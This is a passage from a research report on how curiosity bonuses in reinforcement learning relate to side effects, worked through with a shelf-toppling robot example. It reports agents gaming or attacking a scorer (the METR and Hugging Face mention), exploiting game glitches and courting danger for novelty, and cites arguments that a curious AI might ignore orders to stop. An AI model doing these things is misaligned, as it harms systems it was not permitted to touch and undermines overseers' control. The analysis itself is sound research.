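A network may keep information it has no reason to keep, and 288 numbers have room for information about a shelf. A recent design that also trains on action guesses makes it easier to see how much such features discard in practice. Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf (2026), in *Sensorimotor World Models*, trained an encoder, a forward model and a one-step inverse model together on recorded transitions, without rewards. The inverse model has to recover the action, which prevents the encoder from making prediction trivial by giving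 every image the same features, as it could if the forward model's error were the only loss.

In the simplest test, an action moved a coloured dot on a white background, and the encoder had 64 features. Two directions in feature space carried almost all the variation, one for each dimension of the dot's position. With two dots that moved independently, there were four such directions. With two dots that always moved together, there were still two, and a dot that wandered at random added none. The features encoded what the actions controlled and very little else. However, every action in these tests took effect at once, so they don't show what happens to a delayed effect. The forward loss might make the encoder even less likely to represent the slow shelf, because it also trains the encoder. A shelf that falls with no visible warning is hard to predict from the previous image, and the encoder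 can avoid the prediction error by leaving the shelf out.

### Guessing actions from later observations

*Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models* (Lamb, Islam and colleagues, 2022) proposed a remedy called AC-State. Its inverse model receives the current observation and one from k steps later, and predicts the first action the agent took in between. Training picks k at random, from one up to some maximum. A bottleneck on the encoder's output limits how many distinct states it can represent, so that the encoder keeps only what it needs to predict the action.

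This can make the model represent the slow shelf again. Suppose the maximum is five steps and the robot passes the shelf only once on a trip. One or two steps after the nudge, the shelf still looks the same, so the model can do no better than chance. Three to five steps after it, the shelf is on the floor, so a model that represents the shelf can infer the nudge with certainty. Representing the shelf therefore cuts the average loss from 1 bit to 0.4 bits. With a maximum of two steps, the model would leave the shelf out again.

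Lamb and colleagues also show that learning to guess the action from a single step can merge unrelated states. For example, six states numbered 1 to 6 could form a ring, where one action moves the agent forwards and the other moves it back. An encoder could give the same features to states 1 and 4, to 2 and 5, and to 3 and 6. The inverse model would still guess every action correctly, because a forward move always goes from one pair to the next, but the agent would lose track of which half of the ring it was on.

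Looking further ahead doesn't help in this ring, because the number of steps always determines which member of a pair the agent can have reached. It does help if the agent can also stand still. From state 1, the agent can then reach state 2 in two steps by moving forwards once and standing still once, but it can reach state 5 in two steps only by moving back twice. The first action therefore differs, so the encoder has to tell states 2 and 5 apart.

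Lamb and colleagues found the same failure in a real robot arm. The arm moved at random among nine positions for six hours, in front of a television, flashing lights and toy drinking birds. They trained a second network to predict the arm's position from the features each method had learned. The network was right 99.83 percent of the time with AC-State features and 86.75 percent of the time with one-step inverse features, which caused errors by merging the three positions in the middle row.

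An autoencoder, which learns features by compressing an image and reconstructing it, scored only 20.82 percent. This is a problem for the hopeful view, which relied on image reconstruction to get the shelf into Plan2Explore's model. A loss that penalises every error in the picture also penalises errors about the television, so a model with limited capacity may represent the television at the expense of other details. The comparison is harsh, since Lamb and colleagues were testing for a very compact set of states, and a larger model might have had room for both.

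Given enough data, AC-State provably finds exactly what the agent can control or what affects its control. Lamb and colleagues include objects that a robot arm can manipulate, so the shelf should qualify. But the proof requires the agent's data to cover all the states it can control, which the robot's data in layout 2 do not. It also requires the number of those states to be finite, and Lamb and colleagues say that the problem becomes infeasible when a robot interacts with multiple objects, because the combinations multiply.

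The proof also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other. This rules out irreversible changes, and many of the side effects people most want to prevent are irreversible. The robot can't stand the shelf up again, but a person does so between trips, so the assumption might still hold over a longer period. It would fail if the shelf broke. The proof therefore doesn't guarantee that AC-State will model permanent damage, though it might do so in practice.

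### Four kinds of features in 54 environments

The choice of features determines which surprises earn a bonus. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) compared four choices in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., simulated robots and 3-D mazes. In each case, a forward model predicted the features of the next observation, and its error was the curiosity bonus, the agent's only reward.

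One set of features was the pixels themselves. Another came from a network with fixed random weights. A third came from a variational autoencoder, which compresses each image into a probability distribution. The fourth came from a one-step inverse model, as in the intrinsic curiosity module. Burda and colleagues judged the features by whether they were stable (unchanged during training), compact (few enough to predict easily) and sufficient (containing all the important information).

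| Features | Stable | Compact | Sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | Yes | No | Yes |
| Fixed random network | Yes | Maybe | Maybe |
| Variational autoencoder | No | Yes | Yes |
| One-step inverse model | No | Yes | Maybe |

The "maybe" for inverse features matters most here. Burda and colleagues warned that these features might miss "important aspects of the environment that the agent cannot immediately affect". The slow shelf is one example. If the features leave out the shelf, the forward model can't be wrong about it, and the robot gets no bonus for toppling it. The bonus then neither draws the robot to the shelf nor gets the shelf into a model, and the hopeful view depends on both.

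Pixels worked badly everywhere, probably because small and irrelevant details dominated the errors. They are sufficient in principle, since they contain everything in view, including the shelf, but that didn't help when the model couldn't learn to predict them. The autoencoder did no better than random or inverse features and was somewhat unstable, so the full comparison on Atari covered only the latter two. Agents with inverse features collected more game reward than a randomly acting agent in 75 percent of the games, and agents with random features did so in 70 percent. Inverse features beat random ones in only 55 percent of the games.

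Random features reduce the computation needed for exploration, but their success gives little reason to think that exploring agents understand their surroundings. These features were not trained to capture the effects of the agent's actions, yet agents using them did almost as well as agents using features that were. A high game score is therefore weak evidence that the features behind the bonus include a given object. The forward model still had to learn how the features changed, so these agents did learn some dynamics. Learned features also seemed to transfer better to new levels of Super Mario Bros., which suggests that they had captured something more general.

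### Random network distillation

Random network distillation drops the forward model. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) started from the fact that a neural network usually makes smaller errors on examples similar to those it was trained on. An agent can therefore measure how unfamiliar an observation is by training a network on almost any prediction problem and checking its error. They chose a problem that has a definite answer for every observation and is unrelated to what happens next.

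The method uses two networks. The target network has random weights and never changes. It turns each observation into a list of numbers with no particular meaning. The predictor network receives the same observation and tries to produce the same list. It trains on the observations the agent has collected, and the bonus is its remaining error:

bonus = sum of (predictor's output − target's output)²

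Suppose the target turns an image of the fallen shelf into the numbers 0.4 and −0.2. The predictor has not trained on images of a fallen shelf, and it produces 0.1 and 0.2. The bonus is the sum of the squared differences, 0.3² + 0.4² = 0.25. After the predictor trains on enough images of the fallen shelf, its output gets close to the target's numbers and the bonus approaches zero.

A very powerful predictor might learn to copy the target even on images unlike any it had trained on. The bonus would then disappear before the agent had explored anything. Burda and colleagues tested for this with handwritten digits. They trained the predictor mostly on zeros, plus varying numbers of another digit, and measured its error on new examples of that digit. The error was high when the training set included few examples of the digit and fell as it included more, as a measure of novelty should.

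The predictor receives an image but no action, and it has to describe that image rather than a later one, so it never has to predict a consequence. The bonus for a fallen shelf would be 0.25 whether the robot had knocked it over, a person had pushed it, or it had been lying there all morning. After training, the predictor can turn a picture of a fallen shelf into 0.4 and −0.2, but it still has no information about how shelves come to fall.

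Burda and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, the prediction error in random network distillation can stand for the spread of an ensemble's predictions, much like the spread that gives Plan2Explore its bonus. But Plan2Explore's five networks predict features of the next image, while the ensemble in this argument predicts zero for every observation. Its uncertainty still shows where the agent has little data, which is enough for random network distillation's bonus.

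The agent also has to estimate future bonuses. Burda and colleagues gave the value network two outputs, or value heads, one for future task reward and one for future bonuses. The policy trains on the sum of the two estimates. They separated the two because task rewards should stop when a game ends, while bonuses should continue into the next game. An agent that lost all future bonuses when it lost a game might avoid risky moves that could lead somewhere new. If task rewards also carried on across games, the agent could collect an easy reward near the start, lose on purpose and collect it again. Two heads also allow a different discount factor for each kind of reward. When both kinds stopped at the end of a game and had the same discount factor, two heads were no better than one.

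Suppose the robot in layout 2 has a bonus weight of 1 and a discount factor of 0.9 for both heads. For the six-step trip that touches the shelf, the task head would give 0.531 for the delivery, and the bonus head would give 0.9² × 0.25, or about 0.20, for seeing the fallen shelf. The total of about 0.73 exceeds the 0.656 for the clear route, so the policy learns to go to the shelf. The 0.20 is the closest thing the system has to a forecast, and it predicts only an amount of novelty. A new poster on the wall would have the same value as a fallen shelf if both gave the same prediction error. Once the predictor has learned the image, the correct output for the bonus head is zero, so training no longer preserves even this trace of the shelf.

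Random network distillation can be very good at getting an agent to new places. Without any game reward, it took agents to more than half the rooms on the first level of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. But the method is designed only to steer an agent toward what is new. It could lead the robot to a fallen shelf without teaching it that touching a shelf makes it fall.

### Where each method's knowledge sits

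The table lists what each method learns and whether the part of the agent that chooses actions can access it. AC-State and the sensorimotor world model are methods for learning features rather than bonuses, but they show what a planner can do with access to the features.

| Method | What it predicts | What learns it | Can the acting policy use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit-count bonus | Nothing | A record of visits | Only through the size of the bonus |
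| Intrinsic curiosity module | The last action, and the next observation's features | Encoder, inverse model and forward model, separate from the policy | Only through the size of the bonus |
| Random network distillation | A fixed network's output on the current observation | Predictor network | Only through the size of the bonus |
| BYOL-Explore | Features of observations several steps ahead | World model | Partly, when the policy shares the encoder and memory |
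| Plan2Explore | The next latent state and image, plus five forecasts of image features | World model and five predictors | Yes, the policy trains inside the world model |
| AC-State | The first action on the way to a later observation | Encoder, plus a table of which states follow which actions | Yes, a planner can search the table |
| Sensorimotor world model | The last action, and the next observation's features | Encoder, inverse model and forward model | Yes, a planner uses the forward model |

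The intrinsic curiosity module and the sensorimotor world model predict the same things but use the predictions differently. Pathak and colleagues gave the policy and the curiosity module separate image-processing layers. The policy receives only the prediction error from the module, a single number that shrinks as the forecasts improve. If the forward model learned to forecast a falling shelf perfectly, the policy would receive only a number close to zero. Ivashkov and colleagues let a planner use the forward model directly, which gave competitive results on simple 2-D and 3-D control tasks.

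A policy influenced only through the size of the bonus can still learn something about its environment. Pathak and colleagues found that an agent in Super Mario Bros. learned to kill or dodge enemies with no reward other than curiosity. They suggest that dying kept the agent in parts of the game it already knew, so surviving brought more bonus. The policy had evidently learned something about what enemies do, but as a set of habits, from which it is hard to extract predictions. Such a policy doesn't output a prediction of whether a shelf will fall before it acts, so a designer who later wanted to penalise falling shelves would have no forecast to attach the penalty to.

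The best reply to the sceptical view is that designers don't have to keep the networks separate, as BYOL-Explore shows. Ivashkov and colleagues note that several methods for reinforcement learning from images share an encoder between the policy and an additional prediction task. If predicting the shelf trains the shared encoder to distinguish a standing shelf from a fallen one, the policy receives that distinction too. It can then learn to behave differently around shelves much faster than it could from pixels.

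This reply is right about the architecture, and keeping the networks separate seems to be a feature of particular designs rather than something inherent in bonuses. But sharing a network wouldn't help the agent model a shelf that the features never included. Sharing an encoder trained only to guess which action led from one step to the next would give the policy features that miss the same slow effects, and sharing the predictor from random network distillation would give it features suited to matching a random network's outputs.

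A shared encoder doesn't give the policy predictions either. As with BYOL-Explore, the policy can recognise that the shelf is standing now without using the forward model to predict what the next action will do to it.

### Information that is worth nothing to the robot

The methods so far fall short because of how engineers built them, but more generally, a capable agent may not need an exploration bonus at all. In *A mind needn’t be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, AI safety researcher Nate Soares argues that people confuse three senses of curiosity: something they value for its own sake, a drive that evolution gave them, and a set of behaviours that help in finding things out. Soares says an effective AI probably needs the behaviours, but this doesn't mean it needs the drive or will care about discovery for its own sake.

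*Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that a sufficiently capable AI could instead estimate how useful a piece of information would be and look for it when it was worth the effort. The supplement describes this as the most likely way for a superintelligence to serve the purpose that curiosity serves in people. It adds that an AI that began with a curiosity drive might replace it with this calculation, which wouldn't waste time on things like useless puzzle games.

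Neither text discusses side effects, but the calculation is easy to apply to the shelf, by comparing the robot's best plan with the information and without it. Suppose the robot in layout 2 thinks there is an even chance that the shelf topples when touched. If it learned that the shelf topples, its best plan would be the clear route, worth 0.656. If it learned that the shelf stays up, its best plan would still be the clear route. So:

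value of information = (0.5 × 0.656 + 0.5 × 0.656) − 0.656 = 0

Finding out would also mean taking the longer trip and giving up 0.125. In layout 1 the robot would find out without giving up anything, but the answer would still have no value because the short route is best either way. This is an inference from Lidayan and colleagues' definition, and it assumes the robot is certain that a fallen shelf cannot affect deliveries.

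A small doubt about the shelf is enough to give the robot a reason to learn about it. Suppose the robot in layout 1 has never touched the shelf and thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a fallen shelf blocks the short route and prevents the delivery. Without further information, the short route is worth 0.9 × 0.656, or 0.590, which still beats the long route at 0.531. If the robot could find out beforehand whether the shelf would block the way, it would take the short route nine times in ten and the long one otherwise, for an average of 0.644. The information is therefore worth about 0.053 on that trip. The robot's reason to learn about the shelf lasts until it sees that the way is clear, but it never has a reason to learn that someone will have to pick the shelf up.

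If Anyone Builds It also allows for information whose usefulness isn't obvious in advance. A person who investigates an odd patch of soil might find buried treasure, and an AI could learn from many such cases that odd things are worth investigating when doing so takes little effort. Such an agent might well push the shelf. So the value of zero is an extreme case, which holds for a robot that already knows everything relevant to deliveries. But the agent would be looking for something useful to its task, and would have no task-related reason to keep modelling the shelf after finding nothing useful there.

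Engineers who want better task performance have good reason to make the bonus match how much information is worth to the task. That would remove the bonus for learning about things the task reward ignores, such as shelves. An agent that could calculate that value itself might also stop learning about them.

A commenter on Soares's post objects that an AI has to become capable before it can plan how to get useful information. The commenter expects powerful AIs to have curiosity drives by default, because adding them to the reward works well during training. This has some support from current practice in reinforcement learning, where engineers do use bonuses when task rewards are rare. A default curiosity drive would make the agent more likely to get a bonus for visiting the shelf, but it wouldn't change which features the bonus depends on or which network learns from the visit.

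Another commenter points out that an AI may not need to explore much itself, because people have already recorded so much of their own exploration, including many videos of people doing foolish things. A model trained to predict such footage could learn, without touching a shelf, that shelves fall when something hits them. Whether it did would depend on its training loss and on what people have filmed, not on an exploration bonus.

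## The case that curiosity makes harm easier to reach

On the most pessimistic view, whether the robot's model ever includes the shelf hardly matters, because the bonus rewards knocking the shelf over either way. If the robot does learn from the fall, it has usually already done the damage.

### Agents that play near skulls

Burda and colleagues trained agents with random network distillation to play Montezuma's Revenge. Once an agent had collected every game reward it could reliably get, it often kept playing with things that could kill it. It jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved in between laser gates, and stepped on and off bridges that disappear. Agents in Pitfall!, another Atari game, did similar things.

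Burda and colleagues tentatively suggest that this happens because dangerous states are hard to reach, so the agent's past experience contains fewer of them than of safe states. The predictor network would then have had little practice on images of dangerous states, and the bonus would stay high. A record of the bonus over a single game fits this explanation. Of the peaks they labelled, eight came when the agent narrowly escaped an enemy, four when it lost a life, and two when it picked up an object. However, the highest peak came when the agent first handled a torch.

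If the explanation is right, the agent is attracted to states because they are rare, not because they are dangerous. But harmful states tend to be rare in an agent's records, because designers and task rewards both steer agents away from them. The more reliably a designer keeps the robot away from the shelf, the longer the fallen shelf stays novel to the robot. This kind of bonus therefore works against any precaution that succeeds by making harm rare.

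These agents also lose less by dying, because they count future bonuses from the next game as well as the current one. Agents that explored without any game reward found more rooms this way than when a "game over" cut the bonuses off. Counting bonuses this way is reasonable in a game, but it would be a poor choice for a robot that can't start again.

Hitting the skull can reduce the score by losing a life, so it isn't a side effect the reward ignores, and the agents mostly jumped over the skull rather than into it. Still, the bonus seems well suited to drawing a robot to a shelf two steps from the start, because touching the shelf is a short-term decision. Burda and colleagues found the bonus sufficient for exploring the consequences of short-term decisions, such as whether to touch or avoid an object. It failed at plans that stretch over a whole level, such as saving keys for later doors.

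### Ten toppled shelves

Suppose the robot in layout 2 earns its usual task reward plus a visit-count bonus of 0.5 ÷ √n the nth time it sees the shelf on the floor. It has already driven around so much that nothing else earns it a noticeable bonus. Someone stands the shelf up between trips, and the robot evaluates each trip separately.

The detour to the shelf still costs the robot 0.125 on the delivery, and the robot multiplies a bonus at step 2 by 0.81:

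gain from the detour = 0.81 × 0.5 ÷ √n − 0.125 = 0.405 ÷ √n − 0.125

| Visit to the shelf | Discounted bonus | Gain from the detour |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.405 | 0.280 |
| 4th | 0.203 | 0.078 |
| 9th | 0.135 | 0.010 |
| 10th | 0.128 | 0.003 |
| 11th | 0.122 | −0.003 |

The robot topples the shelf on each of its first ten trips and then leaves it alone. Without the bonus, it would never have touched the shelf. A good model might have learned what happens from the first fall or two, but the bonus depends on how often the robot has seen the fallen shelf, not on what its model still gets wrong.

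The number of falls grows with the square of the starting bonus. Doubling the bonus from 0.5 to 1 gives 42 falls, and halving it to 0.25 gives two. Below about 0.15, the robot never makes the detour. A designer could therefore prevent the problem with a small enough bonus, but would have to know about the shelf to choose the right size. If the detour took five steps instead of six, a starting bonus of 0.5 would cause 38 falls.

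A bonus for disagreement among forecasts could also do less damage. In the earlier example with five forecasts, disagreement about the shelf was worth 0.081 after discounting. With a weight of 1, that is less than the 0.125 the robot loses on the delivery, so it stays on the clear route. With a weight of 2, it goes to the shelf, but only until its forecasts begin to agree.

All of this assumes that someone can stand the shelf up again. If the shelf breaks the first time it falls, the first visit does all the harm, however quickly the bonus fades afterwards. What the robot learns comes too late for that shelf, though it may help with other shelves if the robot's model generalises. The few early falls expected on the hopeful view are acceptable only where people can undo them.

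### An agent that has to try everything

Much of reinforcement learning theory avoids this problem by assuming that an agent can get from any state to any other, and so can recover from every mistake. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) drops this assumption. Its environments need not restart, and they can be any whose probabilities a computer program could calculate.

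They asked what happens to an agent that is sure to find the best behaviour eventually. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and they scale values so that a value of 1 means the maximum reward at every step from now on. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every such environment, with probability 1:

(best possible value from here) − (the agent's value from here) → 0 as time passes

The words "from here" make this a modest requirement. An agent that has fallen into a trap can still meet it by doing as well as any agent could from inside the trap. A weaker version requires only that the gap, averaged over the agent's life so far, shrink to zero.

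The main result also needs what Cohen and colleagues call the No Heaven assumption: in the agent's actual environment, no course of action has a value that approaches 1. The agent may receive the maximum reward infinitely often, but never so steadily that these rewards fill nearly all of the future it cares about.

From this they prove a "try everything" lemma. If a recognisable situation keeps recurring, then for any plan that a program could carry out and any number of steps, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will, with probability 1, follow that plan from that situation for that many steps, infinitely many times.

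The proof works by contradiction. Suppose the robot passes the shelf forever but touches it only fifty times. Imagine a second world that behaves like the real one until the fifty-first touch and then gives the maximum reward forever. A program could simulate this second world, so the robot's guarantee has to hold there too. But the robot never makes the fifty-first touch, so it has the same experiences and behaves the same way in both worlds. In the second world, the best possible value is 1 every time the robot passes the shelf, because one more touch would bring the maximum reward forever. Under the No Heaven assumption, the robot's own value stays below 1. The gap between these values never closes, which contradicts the guarantee. The robot therefore can't stop at fifty touches, or at any other number.

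The theorem follows quickly. For any event at all, with probability 1, either the event happens or it becomes inaccessible. Suppose that some plan, started from a situation that keeps recurring, has at least a 1 percent chance of causing the event. The agent will try the plan infinitely often. The chance that the event still hasn't happened after N separate tries is at most 0.99 multiplied by itself N times, which is 37 percent after 100 tries and about 0.004 percent after 1,000. (For weakly optimal agents, the theorem covers only events that the agent has regular opportunities to cause.)

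An event becomes inaccessible when the agent no longer gets recognisable opportunities to cause it with any fixed chance of success. The paper's title refers to the case where the event is the agent's own destruction. Cohen and colleagues call an agent incapacitated if it can no longer destroy itself. They admit the word would be strange for a chess program, but an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose many abilities before it had no way to destroy itself, much as a mental hospital may have to take away even a patient's pen.

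Making a side effect inaccessible can be much less drastic. If someone bolts the shelf to the wall, the robot can no longer topple it, and deliveries go on as before. But the theorem still implies a heavy burden for the people around the robot, who have to put every harm they care about out of reach before the robot gets to it.

The result concerns a guarantee of optimality rather than exploration bonuses, but it covers some agents that explore out of curiosity. Cohen and colleagues discuss three agents that have the guarantee. Two of them, BayesExp and Inq, explore by seeking the actions they expect to change their beliefs most, which is a form of curiosity based on information gain. The third picks a possible environment at random according to its beliefs and acts as though that environment were the real one. Cohen and colleagues conclude that all three end up destroyed or incapacitated,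 even without the No Heaven assumption.

One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. It bothered him that he might be missing out on something enormous, but he never tried it, whereas an asymptotically optimal agent would have to.

### Agents that stop exploring

An agent without the guarantee can decide that it has explored enough. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a Bayesian agent, which assigns probabilities to the possible environments and updates them as it learns. The agent chooses between two actions, with a discount factor of 0.9. The first always earns 0.5. The second earns 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, and the agent initially assigns a 50% probability to that time never coming.

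At the start, the agent believes there is a one in four chance that the second action already gives reward. Trying it once is then worth 0.5875 on average, compared with 0.5 for sticking with the first action, so a Bayesian agent has good reason to try it. Suppose it does so at step 100 and gets nothing. The probability that the second action will never give reward rises to 102 in 103, and another try is worth less than 0.46, so the agent should stop, judging by its own beliefs. If the second action would have started giving reward at step 500, the agent will never find out. It therefore isn't asymptotically optimal, and the theorem doesn't apply to it. Cohen and colleagues think that giving up seems reasonable, given the consequences of the guarantee. They propose an agent that leaves exploring to a mentor and has a different guarantee.

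The theorem doesn't apply to the robot that stops after ten falls, for the same reason. It also can't be applied to most agents with exploration bonuses, because nobody has shown that they find the best behaviour in every computable environment. The theorem sets no time limit either, so even an agent it covers might take longer to cause a particular harm than anyone would leave it running.

None of this means that an agent is safe for shelves once it stops exploring. A Bayesian agent weighs the possible gains from exploring against the possible losses, both measured in reward. Since the robot's task reward ignores the shelf, touching the shelf lowers its expected reward only by delaying the delivery. The robot might stop because it has nothing more to learn from the shelf, or because detours waste time, but the damage would not affect its decision.

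### Forecasts that serve any goal

Suppose the hopeful view is right and exploring gives the robot an accurate model of the shelf. The model predicts that contact at step 2 will topple the shelf. A robot rewarded for keeping the shelf upright can use this prediction to stay away, but one that earns a reward of 1 for toppling it can use the same prediction to drive straight into it, for a discounted value of 0.81.

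The guarantee that Jin and colleagues proved for reward-free exploration also covers harmful rewards. With ε at 0.1, if some policy always succeeds in leaving the shelf on the floor, the agent can, without exploring further, work out one that succeeds at least 90 percent of the time.

A planner that models the shelf can lead the robot to break it even if nobody wants it broken. Suppose the shelf holds boxes, and the designer later gives the robot a reward of 1 for each box it picks up off the floor. The planner can work out that toppling the shelf would put plenty of boxes on the floor. It would never form this plan if its model left out the shelf, though the robot might still discover by accident that toppling the shelf works.

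A robot that can't predict the fall also can't deliberately prevent it. Better forecasts make an agent more effective at whatever it earns reward for. That helps if the reward includes the side effects people care about, but this report is about rewards that leave them out.

### Curious agents as testers

The most direct evidence that curious agents reach more faults comes from video-game companies. Agents that get into places they shouldn't can help testers find a game's faults before players do.

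In *Improving Playtesting Coverage via Curiosity Driven Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021), Gordillo, Bergdahl and colleagues at the game publisher Electronic Arts built a 3-D map 500 metres long and wide, with elevators, climbable walls and long sequences of jumps, and planted faults in it. They trained 320 agents in parallel with no task reward. An agent earned a reward of 0.5 for reaching a point more than five metres from any the agents had already visited, and the reward for that point fell steadily to zero as visits to it approached 500. After about a day, the agents had covered 90 percent of the map, while agents that acted at random reached only the easy areas.

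The reward made no reference to faults, but the curious agents found many. They got stuck in every trap the team had planted and in one place not intended as a trap. They left the map through a section of wall the team had deliberately made passable. In an early version of the map, they wedged themselves between two objects until the game's physics threw them into the sky. They also got into one of the two areas the team had marked that were meant to be unreachable.

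Sestini, Gisslén and colleagues (2022), another team with members at Electronic Arts, compared curiosity with imitation in *CCPT*. They planted faults in a similar map and rewarded every agent for reaching a goal area. Some agents also earned a random network distillation bonus, while others earned a reward for moving like an expert player. The team's own method, CCPT, varies the balance between the curiosity and imitation rewards from one episode to the next. Afterwards, it picks out routes that reach the goal but still have a high curiosity score, because the designers probably didn't intend them.

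| Reward besides the goal reward | Millions of states covered | Faults found | Faults identified as faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.84 | 1 | 0 |
| Equal mix of curiosity and imitation | 1.14 | 7 | 7 |
| CCPT, with a varying mix | 1.91 | 13 | 13 |
| Curiosity only | 2.39 | 10 | 3 |

Agents driven by curiosity alone reached ten faults, while those driven by imitation alone reached one. Only three of the ten were identified as faults, because it is hard to tell a broken path from an ordinary one without expert routes for comparison. So an agent can reach a fault without the system flagging it. CCPT agents also learned to use some of what they found. One discovered a glitch that let it jump repeatedly in mid-air and learned to use it deliberately to get over a wall.

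A comparison with agents that pursue only a task reward would be more informative about side effects. The closest example is a case study on the ice hockey game NHL 26. In *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery*, Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues (2026) trained agents to score against the game's computer-controlled goalie to find weaknesses in its behaviour. In 20 separate training runs, agents with an ordinary reward for scoring settled on just two kinds of shot. The team then trained agents one after another, withholding the reward from any agent that used the same type of shot as an earlier agent within two metres of where that agent had shot. Ten rounds produced the original two strategies and eight more. When the team first showed its results to the game's developers, six of the strategies matched exploits that human testers had already found.

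Like an exploration bonus, withholding reward from old strategies pushes agents towards what is new, and in this case it uncovered many more weaknesses. The task reward was enough to find the first two. An agent can also look for weaknesses because the information would help with its task. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the OpenAI agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 seemed mainly to be seeking information about how an automated scorer worked. The report's core findings do not mention an exploration bonus.

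Most studies of curiosity-driven game testing measure how much of a game the agents cover. *Curiosity Driven Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for 3D Game Testing* (Ferdous, Kifetew and colleagues, 2025), for example, found that a team of curious agents covered more of a 3-D game than a single agent, in less time. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, also describes the gains from this kind of testing in terms of coverage. Covering more ground makes an agent more likely to run into a fault, but most of the ground contains nothing harmful.

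These results also suggest a defence of curiosity, because an agent that breaks things in a simulator does no real damage, and engineers can use what it finds to prevent damage elsewhere. *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to systems for driving, aircraft collision avoidance and video games. A program generates test scenarios and favours those that are new or seem likely to cause a crash. It measures novelty with a pair of networks like those in random network distillation. The system under test has no curiosity and doesn't change during the search. The program found more crashes, and more kinds of crash, than the best earlier method. After the team used the crashes to repair the systems, a second search found 73 percent fewer faults.

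For the robot, this would mean toppling simulated shelves before it drives past a real one. The simulator would have to include the shelf and let it fall realistically, so someone would have to think of the shelf in advance. The test would also have to count the toppling as a failure, just as He and colleagues had to define a crash before they could search for one.

### Curious agents that avoid dying

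The agents near the skulls took risks, but other curious agents were careful. In their study of 54 environments, Burda and colleagues removed the signal that a game has ended, so dying became an ordinary event with no penalty of its own. The agents, rewarded only for curiosity, still learned to avoid dying. It returned them to familiar parts of the game, where there was little bonus to collect, as Pathak and colleagues suggested for their Super Mario Bros. agent.

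In Breakout, for example, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, and each brick disappears when hit. The longer the game lasts, the more complicated and harder to predict the pattern of remaining bricks becomes. When the agent runs out of lives, the game resets to the full wall, which the agent has seen many times. The agent therefore tries to keep the ball in play, and it scores points along the way even though it earns no reward for them.

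This is a counterexample to the idea that curiosity always draws agents into harm. It is still consistent with the behaviour near the skulls, because an agent that jumps over a skull and survives stays in a rare state and can still reach other new states. In both cases, the agent goes where it can find the most novelty. Burda and colleagues describe death as something the agent avoids "only if it is boring". If dying had led to a new level, the same bonus would have rewarded the agents for dying.

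Toppling the shelf shows the robot something it has rarely seen, and the robot then continues its trip instead of being sent back to familiar surroundings. A curious robot would have reason to protect the shelf if the fall blocked the way to unexplored rooms, because it would lose later bonuses. But if the standing shelf were already blocking the way, the robot would have reason to topple it.

Games may also suit curious agents unusually well. Burda and colleagues suggest that game designers are good at arranging a game so that seeking novelty also leads to progress. People don't design warehouses so that the most surprising events are also the ones the owner wants. Even in games the match isn't perfect, since curious agents scored worse than agents that acted at random in some, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey.

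### Would a curious AI protect people?

Elon Musk made a much more ambitious claim for curiosity in 2023, around the launch of his AI company xAI. He argued that an AI that was as curious as possible and wanted to understand the universe would favour humanity because "humanity is just much more interesting than not". He preferred this to programming morality into an AI, which would raise the question of whose morality to use. Scott Alexander quotes and criticises the proposal in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023).

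Alexander first objects that being interested in something doesn't imply caring about its welfare. Many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and the flies usually fare badly. An AI might find human suffering as interesting as human happiness, or make half of humanity suffer as a control group. It might also lose interest. Scientists have occasionally raised colonies of contented rats to see what would happen, then gone back to experiments that were much worse for the rats. Studying people might not require leaving them alone either, since an AI might learn more efficiently by scanning them and running simulations.

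Exploration bonuses that fade with familiarity already produce this loss of interest. The robot earns almost nothing from a standing shelf it passes every day. If the bonus were its only reason to care about the shelf, the robot would have more reason to change the shelf than to preserve it. People are far more complicated than shelves and might stay interesting for much longer, but Musk's argument works only if they stay more interesting than anything an AI could replace them with.

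Alexander also objects that nobody knows how to give an AI this particular kind of curiosity. Engineers could reward an AI whenever it seemed curious, but many different goals would lead to the same behaviour in training. For instance, the AI might have learned to maximise its knowledge of where every atom in the solar system is, and it could make that knowledge complete by emptying the solar system. He adds that people can tell an AI built to follow orders to be curious and later tell it to stop, whereas an AI built to be curious above all else might not listen. He is sympathetic to including understanding the universe among an AI's goals, but objects to making it the whole plan for safety.

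These are thought experiments about machines far more capable than any game-playing agent, and neither Musk nor Alexander offers experimental evidence. But one of Alexander's examples resembles a failure researchers have seen in much simpler agents. He writes that an AI whose curiosity depended on a mathematical measure of complexity might prefer people to moon rocks but prefer random noise to people.

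## Random events and the noisy-TV problem

In the noisy-TV problem, an agent keeps collecting a bonus for events it can never learn to predict. Researchers have proposed many ways to prevent this, but side effects often involve chance too. For example, a shelf might fall only some of the times a robot touches it, and a method that makes the robot ignore noise could also make it ignore the shelf.

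### A forecast that can't improve

A coin flip can trap a curious agent just as a television showing static can, as Burda and colleagues point out in their work on random network distillation. Score heads as 1 and tails as 0, and let the error be the squared difference between the forecast and the result. The best forecast for a fair coin is 0.5. It misses by 0.5 whichever way the coin lands, so the error is 0.25 on every toss. Any other forecast p does worse on average:

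average error = 0.25 + (p − 0.5)²

The agent can remove the second term by learning, but the 0.25 comes from chance and never goes away. An agent that receives the whole error as its bonus will earn 0.25 per toss forever, even when it has nothing left to learn about the coin.

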